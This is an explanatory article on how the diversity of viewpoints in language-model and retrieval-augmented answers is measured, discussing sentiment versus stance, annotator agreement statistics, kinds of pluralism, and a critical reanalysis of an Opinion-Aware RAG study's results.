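# Measuring the diversity of viewpoints in answers written by language models

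## What it means for an answer to be diverse, and where diversity can be measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many questions on which people disagree. An answer to such a question can give one side, list several, or show how common each view is. Researchers have proposed measures to tell these answers apart, but the measures often give conflicting results. Whether diversity is worth measuring depends on the kind of question.

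Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, compare two questions about tax. The corporate tax rate in the United States is a matter of fact, and each further reliable document should make a reader surer of one number. What owners of small businesses think of tax policy is a matter of opinion. Further documents should show more exactly who thinks what, and an answer that reduces them to a single opinion has lost information. In symbols, let $D$ be the collection of documents and $\theta$ the thing the question asks about. As $D$ grows,

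$$P(\theta \mid D) \to \delta(\theta - \theta^*) \ \text{ for a fact}, \qquad P(\theta \mid D) \to P_{\text{pop}}(\theta) \ \text{ for an opinion}.$$

The term $\delta(\theta - \theta^*)$ puts all the probability on one true value, $\theta^*$. The term $P_{\text{pop}}$ is the distribution of opinions in the population, which may have several peaks.

Even on a question of opinion, we can be uncertain about how opinion is divided. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hotel where 60% of guests are pleased and 40% complain of noise. Ten reviews drawn at random would give the share of complaints with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a thousand would reduce the error to about 1.5. More reviews reduce the uncertainty about the split, but not the disagreement among guests.

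Real collections mix the two kinds of question. A seller who asks for shipping rates on small parcels wants a fact, but a search of a sellers' forum will also return complaints about the last rate increase, as Agrawal and colleagues point out.

### Terms, and a hotel with divided guests

A *viewpoint* is a position on a question together with the main reason for it. *Stance* is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a stated target. Two guests who advise against a hotel, one because of the noise and the other because of the price, share a stance but hold different viewpoints. *Sentiment* is whether the tone of a text is positive, negative or neutral, whatever the text argues for. A furious letter against plans to close the hotel has a negative tone but a favourable stance towards the hotel. *Evidence type* is the kind of support offered for an opinion, such as a night spent in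 the hotel, a friend's story or a count of complaints.

Agrawal and colleagues combine tone and strength in a seven-step sentiment-intensity score that runs from -30 (strongly negative) through 0 to +30 (strongly positive). In this example, the pleased guests score +20 and the complaining guests score -20. Three imaginary answers to the question "What do guests think of this hotel?" divide their content as follows.

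| | Praise | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The guests | 60% at +20 | 40% at -20 |
| Answer A | 100% at +20 | none |
| Answer B | 60% at +10 | 40% at -20 |
| Answer C | 50% at +30 | 50% at -30 |

Answer A leaves out the views of two in five guests. Answer B gets the shares right but understates the praise. Answer C includes both views but gets their shares and strength wrong. The guests' average score is +4, a lukewarm approval that none of them expressed, so the average doesn't help us choose among the three answers.

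### Four places to measure

Many systems answer questions like this by *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. The software usually fetches documents by top-k retrieval. It turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It then ranks the documents by how close their embeddings are to the question's and gives the model the k closest. In the studies below, k ranges from 5 to 60.

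That ranking does not depend on how common an opinion is, but Thakur and colleagues argue that it tends to favour the larger group of similar reviews, here the positive ones. The summary may then leave out the complaints even though each of its sentences is based on a genuine review.

Researchers can measure diversity in the retrieved documents, in one answer, across many answers a model gives to the same question, or in the impression a reader takes away. Published results about one of these are often worded like results about the others.

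**From documents to an answer.** A model can draw only on the reviews it receives and what it learned in training, so one-sided documents make a diverse answer harder to write, but balanced documents don't guarantee one. Given six pleased reviews and four complaints, the same split as among the hotel's guests, a model could still write answer A. Thakur and colleagues measured how much answers improve when documents are selected to match the population's split of opinion. A model wrote answers from five of these documents at a time, and a panel of five language models compared each answer with one written from ordinary top-k documents. Over 156 questions, the panel called 97 pairs a tie, preferred the answer from matched documents 51 times, and preferred the ordinary one 8 times. On one of the three collections, the method had improved the documents only slightly, which may account for some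 of the ties. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that a cruder method, simply adding retrieval to prompts that ask for diversity, lowered the quality of answers and brought no meaningful gain in diversity.

A balanced answer also does not show that its sources disagreed. Agrawal and colleagues print a ChatGPT answer to the small-business question that moves evenly between approval and complaint. A reader cannot tell from it whether the sources were divided in that way or whether the model tends to produce balanced answers.

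Suppose a hundred people ask about the hotel. Sixty get an answer containing only praise, and forty get one containing only complaints. Together, the answers exactly match the split of opinion among the guests, but each person has read only one side.

Turning a raw language model into an assistant can increase the diversity of views within each answer while making its answers to the same question more alike. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared a base version of the model Llama 2 with its chat version, which had gone through *alignment*, the further training that makes a model helpful in conversation. Each version answered 434 short controversial questions five times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model answered "both" much more often, and its answers were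 about eleven times as long. Its five answers to a question also resembled each other more, with an average overlap in vocabulary between two answers of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the base model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

Results across many answers also depend on how the researcher asks. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, gave models tasks with many valid answers, such as writing a short story about a well-known chemist. Ten separate requests produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Every model produced more names within the same limit of ten answers when the researchers asked for several answers at once or made follow-up requests for alternatives. These tasks don't concern opinions, but measurements of viewpoint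 diversity face the same difficulty, and a figure for a model's diversity means little without the procedure that produced it.

Well-rounded individual answers also don't guarantee diversity across a sample. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports that sampled book reviews adequately addressed the various aspects of a book but offered similar perspectives. Reviews from GPT 4.1 covered 36% of the groups of perspectives, compared with 98% for human reviews. Giving the model a range of personas raised its coverage only to 50%.

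Readers may misjudge how divided opinion is even when an answer gives the exact proportions. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people a table with the number of experts for, against and undecided on a question, or the number of critics who liked a film. Some participants also saw one comment from each side, with an explanation of how Koehler had picked it. Although these participants had all the information the others had, they distinguished less clearly between near-unanimous and divided cases when rating expert agreement, and they perceived less agreement overall.

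Showing people more of the range may not help them grasp it either. In *How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026), 63 people each discussed hunting with a dialogue system that presented five viewpoints. The system chose viewpoints by the same rule for everyone, but for one group it recorded each viewpoint's stance as a single score from 1 to 5, and for the other as separate stances on five concepts. The viewpoints each person saw covered an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of concept and stance when stances were recorded separately, compared with 11.0 under the single score. Participants then tried to reconstruct one of the viewpoints they had seen by marking its stance on the five concepts. The group with broader coverage got 48.7% right and the other group 43.9%, where guessing would give 33.3%. With so few participants, the gap is compatible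 with either no effect or a fair-sized one.

The reader's impression includes more than one thing to measure. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read a balanced text about data privacy, either in the original or after AI systems had passed it along a chain many times. Readers of the later version perceived less diversity of perspective and reported understanding the issue less well. Their view of whether the issue has a correct answer did not change, so a questionnaire with only that question would have missed the loss.

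### Three aims

How diverse an answer ought to be is a separate matter. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, start from a distinction between correct and reasonable answers. A correct answer is one that somebody can verify conclusively, or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of a significant part of the population. All the reasonable answers to a question together make up its Overton window, a term borrowed from political science. The paper then defines three kinds of pluralism:

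- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers, usually by bringing them together in one response.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully takes up a given perspective when someone asks for it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a stated population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism requires the defensible positions to appear, such as broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A test of steerable pluralism might be to request an answer that puts people with limited mobility first, then check whether the answer keeps to that priority. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three positions, distributional pluralism requires answers in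 those proportions. Success at one kind of pluralism is no evidence of success at another. More variety is also not always better, since answers should largely agree when the population does.

Hotel answer A fails the Overton test if the complaints count as reasonable. B and C both pass if one complaint about noise can represent all the complaints. Only B presents views in the same proportions as the guests held them, though it understates how pleased the satisfied guests were. None of the three answers tests steerability, because nobody asked for a particular perspective. If someone had asked what light sleepers think of the hotel, an answer made up entirely of noise complaints might have been right.

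Distributional pluralism concerns how likely a model is to give each answer, so it is measured over many answers. The hundred one-sided answers about the hotel satisfy it. Work on RAG applies the same idea to the proportions of opinion within a set of documents or a single answer. The term *distributional fidelity* fits this second use and means how closely the proportions of opinion in an answer match those in a *reference population*, the people or texts chosen for comparison.

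Each aim has a problem. An answer that lists every reasonable view without weights can create a false balance between a common view and a rare one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each view, but balanced comments still affected the judgement of Koehler's readers even when they saw precise numbers. Steering requires somebody to decide which perspectives are acceptable, and defining a group broadly can lead to stereotypes. Distributional pluralism needs a target population, and nobody has settled what that should be for a general chatbot. It also reproduces common opinions even when they are harmful.

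Most research has pursued the distributional and steerable aims. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that specified both an aim and a human group to measure against. Some works used more than one combination of aim and group, so there were 38 combinations in total: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures Overton pluralism directly by asking people who hold each view whether a given answer represents them. The result depends on both the answer and the reader's impression of it.

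### The Opinion-Aware RAG study

Much of the evidence about retrieval comes from an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon, some of whom also worked on the study by Thakur and colleagues. Their system, Opinion-Aware RAG, changes the *index*, the searchable store from which the software fetches documents, but not the source texts.

Some of the texts were from six months of discussion on forums for e-commerce sellers, with more than 10,000 documents from about 8,000 sellers. The rest were 6,256 reviews of three hotels in Las Vegas, Bangkok and Honolulu, taken from a public dataset of hotel reviews.

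A plain index held the original texts. For the enriched index, a language model read each text and listed the topics it discussed. For each topic, the model recorded the sentiment, its strength, and details such as emotional markers and the type of evidence (first-hand experience, hearsay or data). For forum posts, it also recorded facts about the author, such as how long the person had been selling. The researchers then split each text into one document per topic and stored the labels with it. For example, a post that praises the moderators and attacks the fees would become two documents, one favourable and one hostile. Either splitting or labelling could affect what the software retrieves, so the researchers also tested an index of split texts without labels.

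The forum indexes received 48 questions and the hotel indexes received 57. A typical question was a request for a detailed overview of what sellers think about community management and moderators. Each question went to both the plain and the enriched index, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an answer from the retrieved results.

Most of the measurements concern the retrieved documents: how widely their sentiment scores spread, how far they lie from the sentiment of the whole collection, and how many evidence types they include. In the one human test of the answers themselves, five people chose between paired answers to the 48 forum questions. The theory behind the study also includes the distribution of opinion that a reader infers from an answer, but the researchers did not measure it.

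Agrawal and colleagues chose topics on which opinion was divided, as measured by *entropy*, which is zero when everyone agrees and grows as opinions spread more evenly over the categories. A topic needed a sentiment entropy of at least 0.6. With two categories and entropy in bits, a split of 85% to 15% just qualifies at 0.61, as does the hotel's 60% to 40% at 0.97, but 90% to 10% falls short at 0.47. The study used four forum topics and fifteen hotel topics. The filter makes sense for a first demonstration, but they warn that it may overstate the benefit compared with an even sample of questions. When nearly all guests agree, there are few dissenting reviews for plain retrieval to miss.

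## Why sentiment is not stance, and how reliably texts can be labelled

Agrawal and colleagues score documents by sentiment, but someone who asks what people think of a policy usually wants to know their stance. Four invented comments on a plan to ban cars from a city's main street show how sentiment and stance can differ.

| Comment | Tone | Stance on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Two more cyclists hit this week and the council is still dithering. Ban the cars, you cowards." | Negative | For |
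| "The drawings are lovely and the planners were a pleasure to talk to. I would keep the street open to cars." | Positive | Against |
| "The ban goes much too far. It will ruin my shop." | Negative | Against |
| "The ban is feeble. It lets in taxis and vans, so I oppose it." | Negative | Against |

Sorting by tone puts the angry supporter with the two angry opponents. If we sort by stance instead, all three opponents end up together, and we have to compare their viewpoints to see that one wants a weaker ban and another a stricter one.

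People can hold the same stance for many different reasons. In *Prompt, Condition, and Generate*, Christensen, Yadav and Belongie (2023) had workers match social media posts on 12 controversial topics to short statements of a perspective, such as "human cloning is wrong". Experts had drawn up about 40 statements for each topic. Labelling the same posts only as for or against would reduce these roughly 40 categories to two.

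### How often tone gives the wrong stance

In *Sentiment is not stance*, Bestvater and Monroe (2023) compared tone with stance in three sets of American political texts: tweets about the 2017 Women's March, survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump, and tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. They labelled the tweets by hand. For the survey answers, they inferred tone from whether the question asked what made people proud or hopeful, or what made them angry or worried, and took stance from each person's separate rating of Trump. The percentages below were calculated from their counts.

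| | Women's March | Trump | Kavanaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 19,612 | 7,146 | 3,660 |
| Correlation of tone and stance | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Texts whose tone matches their stance | 78% | 76% | 49% |
| Approval, judging by tone | 70% | 43% | 25% |
| Approval, judging by stance | 87% | 40% | 54% |

Most of the negative tweets about the march (63%) came from people who approved of it and were angry at the incoming government. In the Kavanaugh tweets, both sides were mostly angry, and tone predicted stance no better than chance. Tone gave the wrong stance for about a quarter of the Trump answers, but the errors largely cancelled out, so the overall approval rate was only three points off. A plausible overall rate is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels are right.

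Even software that labels sentiment accurately can label stance poorly. On the Trump answers, a language model trained to recognise sentiment had an F1 score of 0.875 for sentiment but 0.724 for stance. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The same model trained on stance scored 0.854 for stance. On the Kavanaugh tweets, the sentiment-trained model scored 0.954 for sentiment but did little better than chance on stance.

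Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, tested how well stance can be predicted from sentiment alone. They collected stance and sentiment labels for 4,163 tweets on five targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. They then predicted stance from the human sentiment labels, treating positive tweets as either in favour or against, whichever worked better for each target. The average F-score across the five targets was 53.1 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the target's most common stance. With all the tweets pooled, the sentiment rule scored 57.2 and the constant guess scored 65.2. A simple classifier trained on the tweets' wording beat both methods on both measures, scoring 58.0 on average across targets and 69.0 on the pooled tweets.

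One reason for the poor result is that people often express a stance by talking about something else. A tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is positive in tone but implies opposition to Donald Trump. About 27% of the tweets that opposed a target gave an opinion of something else. The sentiment rule scored 61.0 on tweets about the target and 30.0 on tweets about something else.

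Sentiment is a better guide to stance in product and hotel reviews than in writing about policy. People write reviews to judge a product or hotel, so an angry review is rarely a recommendation, and the star rating can be used to check the label. In writing about policy, people can support a measure by attacking the problem it is meant to fix. The seller forums in the Opinion-Aware RAG study contain a good deal of this kind of text, so their sentiment scores are a weaker guide to stance than those of the hotel reviews.

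### From a post to a set of labels

For the forums, Agrawal and colleagues gave the labelling model a list of 98 topics at three levels of detail and told it to prefer the most specific match. Take an invented post that calls for two records, one per topic: "The moderators were the only people who helped me get my account back. The new fees cost me $400 last month, and another seller tells me they're about to rise again." A reasonable pair of records would be:

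| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Moderators | Fees |
| Sentiment | Positive | Negative |
| Intensity | High | Medium |
| Emotional markers | Satisfaction | Frustration, anxiety |
| Business impact | High | Medium |
| Evidence type | Personal | Personal, anecdotal or data |
| Sentiment-intensity score | +30 | -20 |

The model also added a supporting quotation and rated its confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers calculated the score afterwards. Each record allows only one evidence type, so for the fees the model would have to choose between the seller's own loss, the other seller's rumour and the dollar figure.

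Recording sentiment separately for each topic brings it closer to stance, since praise for the moderators no longer offsets anger about the fees. But sentiment and stance can still differ. The published instructions define the evidence types but not sentiment, so a seller who is furious about counterfeit goods and demands stricter identity checks could easily be recorded as negative under "identity checks", despite supporting them.

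The model could also label sentiment as "mixed", but the conversion to numbers covers only positive, neutral and negative. Treating "mixed" as zero would give a guest who loved the room and hated the noise the same score as one who only listed the facilities. If five reviews score +20 and five score -20, the standard deviation is 20. If ten guests instead each praise and criticise the hotel equally, every score is zero and so is the standard deviation, although the reviews contain just as much praise and criticism. Leaving out mixed records would lose those guests' opinions. Splitting the topic further, into room and noise, would keep both opinions.

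Mohammad and colleagues lost the same information when they merged tweets that were both positive and negative with tweets that were neither. The merged class held only about 7% of their tweets, so the loss was limited. Reviews and forum posts are longer and leave more room for mixed feelings.

A researcher can ask a language model to label a text's stance directly. *IssueBench* (2025) did this for model-written texts about political issues, using five labels from wholly in favour to wholly against. The "mostly" labels on each side were for texts that briefly acknowledge the other side. The best of 13 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.77 against human labels, and 0.88 when "mostly" and "wholly" were merged. It almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. Newer models may well do better. A review of earlier work, *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), says that models come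 close to human labellers and are likely to fail on the texts that people also find hard, but warns that a model's own political slant can affect its labels.

The choice of labelling model can change a diversity score considerably. When Agrawal and colleagues fetched 20 results per question from the plain index, the standard deviation of the sentiment-intensity scores was 9.12 with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.53 with labels from Mistral Large. The average number of distinct emotional markers was 7.2 with Claude's labels and 3.2 with Mistral's. The plain index contains no labels, so the gap most likely comes from the labelling, not the documents. Scores from studies that use different labelling models are therefore not comparable, even on the same scale.

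### Three annotators and two verdicts

People disagree about labels too. Three annotators labelled 129 forum posts for Agrawal and colleagues, with a raw agreement of 80.6%. Researchers usually correct such figures for the agreement expected by chance. Two common corrected measures, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1, are both 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.845. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa below 0.4 is poor. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the high share of positive votes (91%) and consider AC1 the more suitable measure.

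The two statistics share one formula,

$$\frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_a$ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. They differ in how they calculate $P_e$. With two possible labels, and a share $p$ of votes for the first,

$$P_e^{\text{kappa}} = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad P_e^{\text{AC1}} = 2p(1-p).$$

The published figures are consistent if there were two labels and 80.6% is the share of posts on which all three annotators agreed (104 of 129). On each of the other 25 posts, one of the three pairs of annotators would have agreed, so agreement across all pairs would be 87.1%. The table compares these posts with a hypothetical set that has the same pairwise agreement but votes split evenly between the two labels.

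| | Even votes | The forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive votes | 50% | 91% |
| Pairs that agree | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Chance agreement, kappa | 50% | 83.1% |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 50% | 16.9% |
| AC1 | 0.74 | 0.845 |

Two annotators who each voted positive at random 91% of the time would agree on 83.1% of posts. The real annotators agreed on 87.1%, only slightly more, so their kappa is low. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises as the votes become more one-sided, while AC1's falls and can never exceed 50%.

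Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 for such cases. In their example, three people classified 57 medical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. The low kappa makes sense because they barely agreed on which trials were community trials. One person gave no trial that label, and the others gave it to four and six. These totals and the agreement rate imply that only one trial got the label from two people. The high AC1 is therefore almost no evidence of whether they could recognise a community trial.

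The same check gives similarly discouraging results for the forum posts. About 36 of the 387 votes were for the rare label. When one annotator chose it, another agreed only 30.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the common label. All three can have agreed on the rare label for at most three posts. Random voting at the same rates would have produced 9.3% agreement on the rare label. The kappa of 0.23 means that the observed agreement covers 23% of the distance from this chance level to perfect agreement.

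AC1 does not settle the matter, because it gives a fair summary of how often the annotators agreed overall, while kappa reflects how poorly they agreed on the rare label. In a study of diversity, the rare label may be the dissent that researchers are trying to find. How much this matters here depends on what a positive vote meant, which Agrawal and colleagues do not say. If the annotators were accepting or rejecting the model's labels, 91% would be a good sign about the model. If they were labelling opinions themselves, the figures measure people's consistency, not the model's accuracy.

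Readers also can't grade AC1 on the scale meant for kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a pair of clinicians whose diagnoses of one personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On that scale, their agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Reporting agreement separately for each label, using a sample with enough examples of the rare one, would be more informative than either statistic.

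### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers often resolve disagreement between annotators by majority vote, or discard the posts that cause it. Mohammad and colleagues set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed about stance. Average agreement rose from 73% to 82%, partly because the hardest texts had been removed. A majority vote on the 129 forum posts would give the rare label to 5 to 11 posts, depending on how the votes fell, and would discard a lone dissenting vote on at least 14 others.

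The alternative is a *soft label*, which records how the votes divided. *Embracing Diversity* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2025) tested soft labels on news articles that search engines had returned for 57 controversial queries. Three people had labelled each article as "for", "against", "neutral" or "off-topic", with a kappa of 0.35. Two "for" votes and one "neutral" vote became roughly 0.6 "for", 0.2 "neutral" and 0.1 for each of the other labels. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised F1 for two older language models, from 57.2 to 61.9 for RoBERTa-large and from 33.8 to 46.8 for BERT-large.

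The test set had only 139 articles, so the gain for RoBERTa-large was just six more correct answers. The soft-label version of that model also had a larger average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, at 0.12 compared with 0.04 for the majority version. Soft labels brought no real gain when three language models supplied the votes in place of people. The three models all agreed on only 11% of the articles, and nearly all the classifiers trained on their votes gave every article the same label. The researchers had also removed articles on which all three labellers disagreed, where soft labels have the most to add.

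Soft labels are useful for measuring diversity because a minority reading still counts towards the total, but they can be misinterpreted. If two annotators read a post as praise and one reads it as sarcasm, the split shows uncertainty about which opinion the author holds. A researcher who treats it as a division of opinion among authors will overestimate how much they disagree.

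## Spread of sentiment

One way to measure diversity is to give each text a sentiment score and calculate how widely the scores spread. On the seven-step scale that Agrawal and colleagues use, scores run from -30 to +30 in steps of 10. *Sentiment spread* is the standard deviation of these scores. If a share $p_i$ of the texts has the score $x_i$, then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i\,(x_i - \mu)^2}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i p_i\,x_i .$$

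The hotel's guests have an average score of +4. The praise is 16 points above this average and the complaints are 24 points below it, so the spread is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 16^2 + 0.4 \times 24^2} = 19.6$. The table gives the same calculation for the three imaginary answers, and the entropy of the split between praise and complaints.

| | Average score | Sentiment spread | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
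| The guests | +4 | 19.6 | 0.97 |
| Answer A (praise only) | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B (right shares, muted praise) | -2 | 14.7 | 0.97 |
| Answer C (half rapture, half fury) | 0 | 30 | 1.00 |

Sentiment spread correctly gives answer A a low score. But it gives answer C 30, the highest possible score, even though C caricatures what the guests think. Answer B is closer to their actual views and scores only 15. A larger spread is therefore not better in itself, and we can only judge whether a spread is too large or too small by comparing it with the spread in some population.

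Entropy has different faults. It depends only on the share in each category, so it is the same for answer B as for the guests, and slightly higher for answer C. It also ignores the distance between categories. If half the guests scored +20 and half +30, the entropy over the seven scores would be 1 bit, more than for the real guests, even though nobody had complained and the spread was only 5. If guests were divided evenly among all seven scores, the spread would be 20, almost the same as for the real guests, but the entropy would be 2.81 bits.

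When opinion falls into two camps, the formula for the spread reduces to $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $d$ is the distance between the camps and $p$ is the share in one of them. Swapping the shares doesn't change the spread, so an answer with 40% praise and 60% complaints also scores 19.6, though it gets the majority wrong. An answer with 60% at +30 and 40% at -10 gets the same score, though it exaggerates the praise and softens the complaints. The spread also barely changes near an even split. With camps 40 points apart, raising the minority from 10% to 20% increases the spread from 12 to 16, but raising it from 40% to 50% adds only 0.4.

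Thakur and colleagues tested a comparison method, a determinantal point process, that directly favours sets of documents whose sentiment scores lie far apart. On seller forums, the documents it chose matched the population's opinions slightly worse than ordinary top-k results did, with a Wasserstein distance of 11.69 compared with 10.33. On hotel and car reviews it did much better than top-k, though it also found far more on-topic reviews. They object that spreading documents apart sets no target for how many documents each step of the scale should have, so the method has little left to optimise once each occupied step has one document.

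### Results for the forums and hotels

In the Opinion-Aware RAG study, enriching the index increased the spread of sentiment in the documents retrieved for the 48 forum questions. With 20 documents per question and a hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, the spread rose 26.8%, from 9.12 to 11.56. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. With embeddings alone, the spread rose from 8.93 to 10.84.

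Agrawal and colleagues also found a larger spread with the enriched index at every other retrieval depth they tried, but the difference shrank as the software fetched more documents.

| Documents per question | Plain index | Enriched index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.10 | 13.51 | 34% |
| 20 | 9.12 | 11.56 | 27% |
| 40 | 8.11 | 9.68 | 19% |
| 60 | 7.28 | 8.52 | 17% |

The relative gain hardly depended on which language model did the labelling. It was 26.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 27.4% with Qwen 235B and 24.2% with Mistral Large, even though the absolute scores differed widely between models.

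Gains varied more by type of question. They were 38.9% for questions about business impact, 34.1% for emotions, 33.5% for processes, 29.1% for requests for an overview, 23.5% for requests for specific examples, and only 6.2% for questions about sellers' experiences. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the questions about experiences already drew out varied personal accounts, and the plain index did have its largest spread on them, at 10.64. The averages across types match the overall figures, which suggests that there were only eight questions of each type. That would be too few to read much into the ranking.

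The hotel results are less certain. Spread rose by 5.04 points for the hotel in Las Vegas, 7.09 for the one in Bangkok and 3.00 for the one in Honolulu. However, the count of distinct emotional markers was the only diversity measure that rose significantly. Spread also rose on the forums, but the hotel gains are weak evidence on their own.

### Splitting posts without labelling them

The index of split posts without labels shows how much of the gain comes from splitting alone. The table gives the results at 20 documents per question.

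| | Spread, Claude | Spread, Mistral | Emotional markers, Claude | Emotional markers, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain index | 9.12 | 6.53 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Split posts, no labels | 13.1 | 7.37 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Split posts with labels | 11.56 | 8.11 | 8.9 | 4.1 |

Splitting alone increased the spread of sentiment with both models. The labels removed more than a third of that gain when added with Claude, but with Mistral they produced about half of the full method's gain. These results give little support to the idea that a search finds more varied opinions because the index records what the opinions are.

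The labels consistently increased the number of distinct emotional markers. This may be partly because the enriched documents contain words such as "frustration" and "hope", which a search can match directly when a question is about how sellers feel.

Splitting may have an effect simply because it makes documents easier to find. A long post about fees, moderators and shipping has an embedding that reflects all three topics, so for a question about moderators it may rank below a shorter post that is only loosely related. Once the post is split, the part about moderators is ranked separately. If this is the reason for the effect, the search would return more documents about the right topic, whatever opinions they expressed.

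### How much of the gain is better relevance?

The study measured the *entity match rate*, the share of retrieved documents that discuss the thing the question asks about. With 20 documents retrieved per question, the rate was 24.8% (about five documents) in the plain index and 35.4% (about seven) in the enriched one, so most of the retrieved documents were off topic in both.

The effect of those off-topic documents on the spread depends on how they are scored, which Agrawal and colleagues do not say. Their figures for business impact suggest that documents with no label on the topic were scored as zero. Impact has only three values, 10, 20 and 30, so its standard deviation can't exceed 10, or 10.3 under the formula for samples of 20. The published average standard deviations are 10.55 for the plain index and 12.08 for the enriched one, so some documents must have had values outside the scale.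 When the researchers counted only on-topic documents, the averages fell to 4.45 and 5.47, well within the limit.

If off-topic documents also count as zero for sentiment, they can create spread where there is no disagreement. Suppose a search returns 20 documents, of which five are complaints at -20 and 15 are off topic. The spread is 8.7, although every document about the hotel is a complaint. Replacing two of the off-topic documents with complaints would raise it to 9.5. If the original five on-topic documents were instead three of praise at +20 and two complaints at -20, matching the guests' split, the spread would be 9.9.

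More generally, let $m$ be the match rate, and let $\mu_{\text{on}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{on}}$ be the average and spread of the on-topic documents. With all other documents at zero,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} = \sigma_{\text{on}}^2 + (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{on}}^2 .$$

If a better search finds more on-topic documents with the same mix of opinions, the right-hand side changes little, so squared spread divided by match rate should stay roughly constant. This ratio should rise if the search finds more varied opinions. The table applies this test to the published figures. Its last column shows the spread the enriched index would have had if it had improved on the plain one only in match rate.

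| Documents | Match rate, plain | Match rate, enriched | $\sigma^2/m$, plain | $\sigma^2/m$, enriched | Actual spread, enriched | Spread expected from match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.7% | 48.5% | 312 | 376 | 13.51 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 24.8% | 35.4% | 335 | 377 | 11.56 | 10.9 |
| 40 | 16.9% | 24.6% | 389 | 381 | 9.68 | 9.8 |
| 60 | 13.3% | 19.0% | 398 | 382 | 8.52 | 8.7 |

This arithmetic is approximate and does not come from Agrawal and colleagues. It treats averages over 48 questions as a single search and assumes the inference about zeros is correct. Still, the ratio stays between about 310 and 400 while the match rate varies almost fourfold. Better relevance would account for most of the gain at 10 and 20 documents and all of it at 40 and 60. It would also explain why spread falls as the software fetches more documents. Sixty documents from the plain index include only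 about eight on the right topic, and the zeros from the other 52 lower the spread.

The same reasoning could explain the split-only result with Claude. At a ratio of about 380, a match rate of 45% would be enough to produce a spread of 13.1. The study gives no match rate for that index, so this is a guess.

Among on-topic documents alone, spread rose 16%, from 14.29 to 16.57, which may reflect a real effect. However, this result lacks the star that marks the study's strongest findings, and part of the increase may come from the number of documents. Standard deviations from very small sets tend to be too low, so sets averaging seven on-topic documents would show a slightly higher spread than sets averaging five, even with the same mix of opinions.

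Relevance matters in the later study too. When Thakur and colleagues removed off-topic hotel reviews, without considering sentiment, the distance between the retrieved documents and the population's opinions fell by 45.7%. On the seller forums, where many questions had too few on-topic documents, the same filter reduced the distance by only 11.6%.

Better relevance is still useful, since a seller who asks about moderators is better served by seven posts about them than by five. But more relevant posts don't necessarily express a wider range of opinion, and the enriched index drew on a narrower range of sellers overall. A fair test of diversity would compare sets with the same number of on-topic documents and leave off-topic ones out of the score.

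### Narrow sentiment in model-written reviews

Spread can also be measured across many texts that a model writes for the same request. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) calls it *generative monoculture* when a model's output is less varied than the human texts it could have learned from. Each comparison uses a particular attribute, such as sentiment or topic, and a particular measure of variety, such as entropy or standard deviation, so a model can show generative monoculture in one attribute but not in another.

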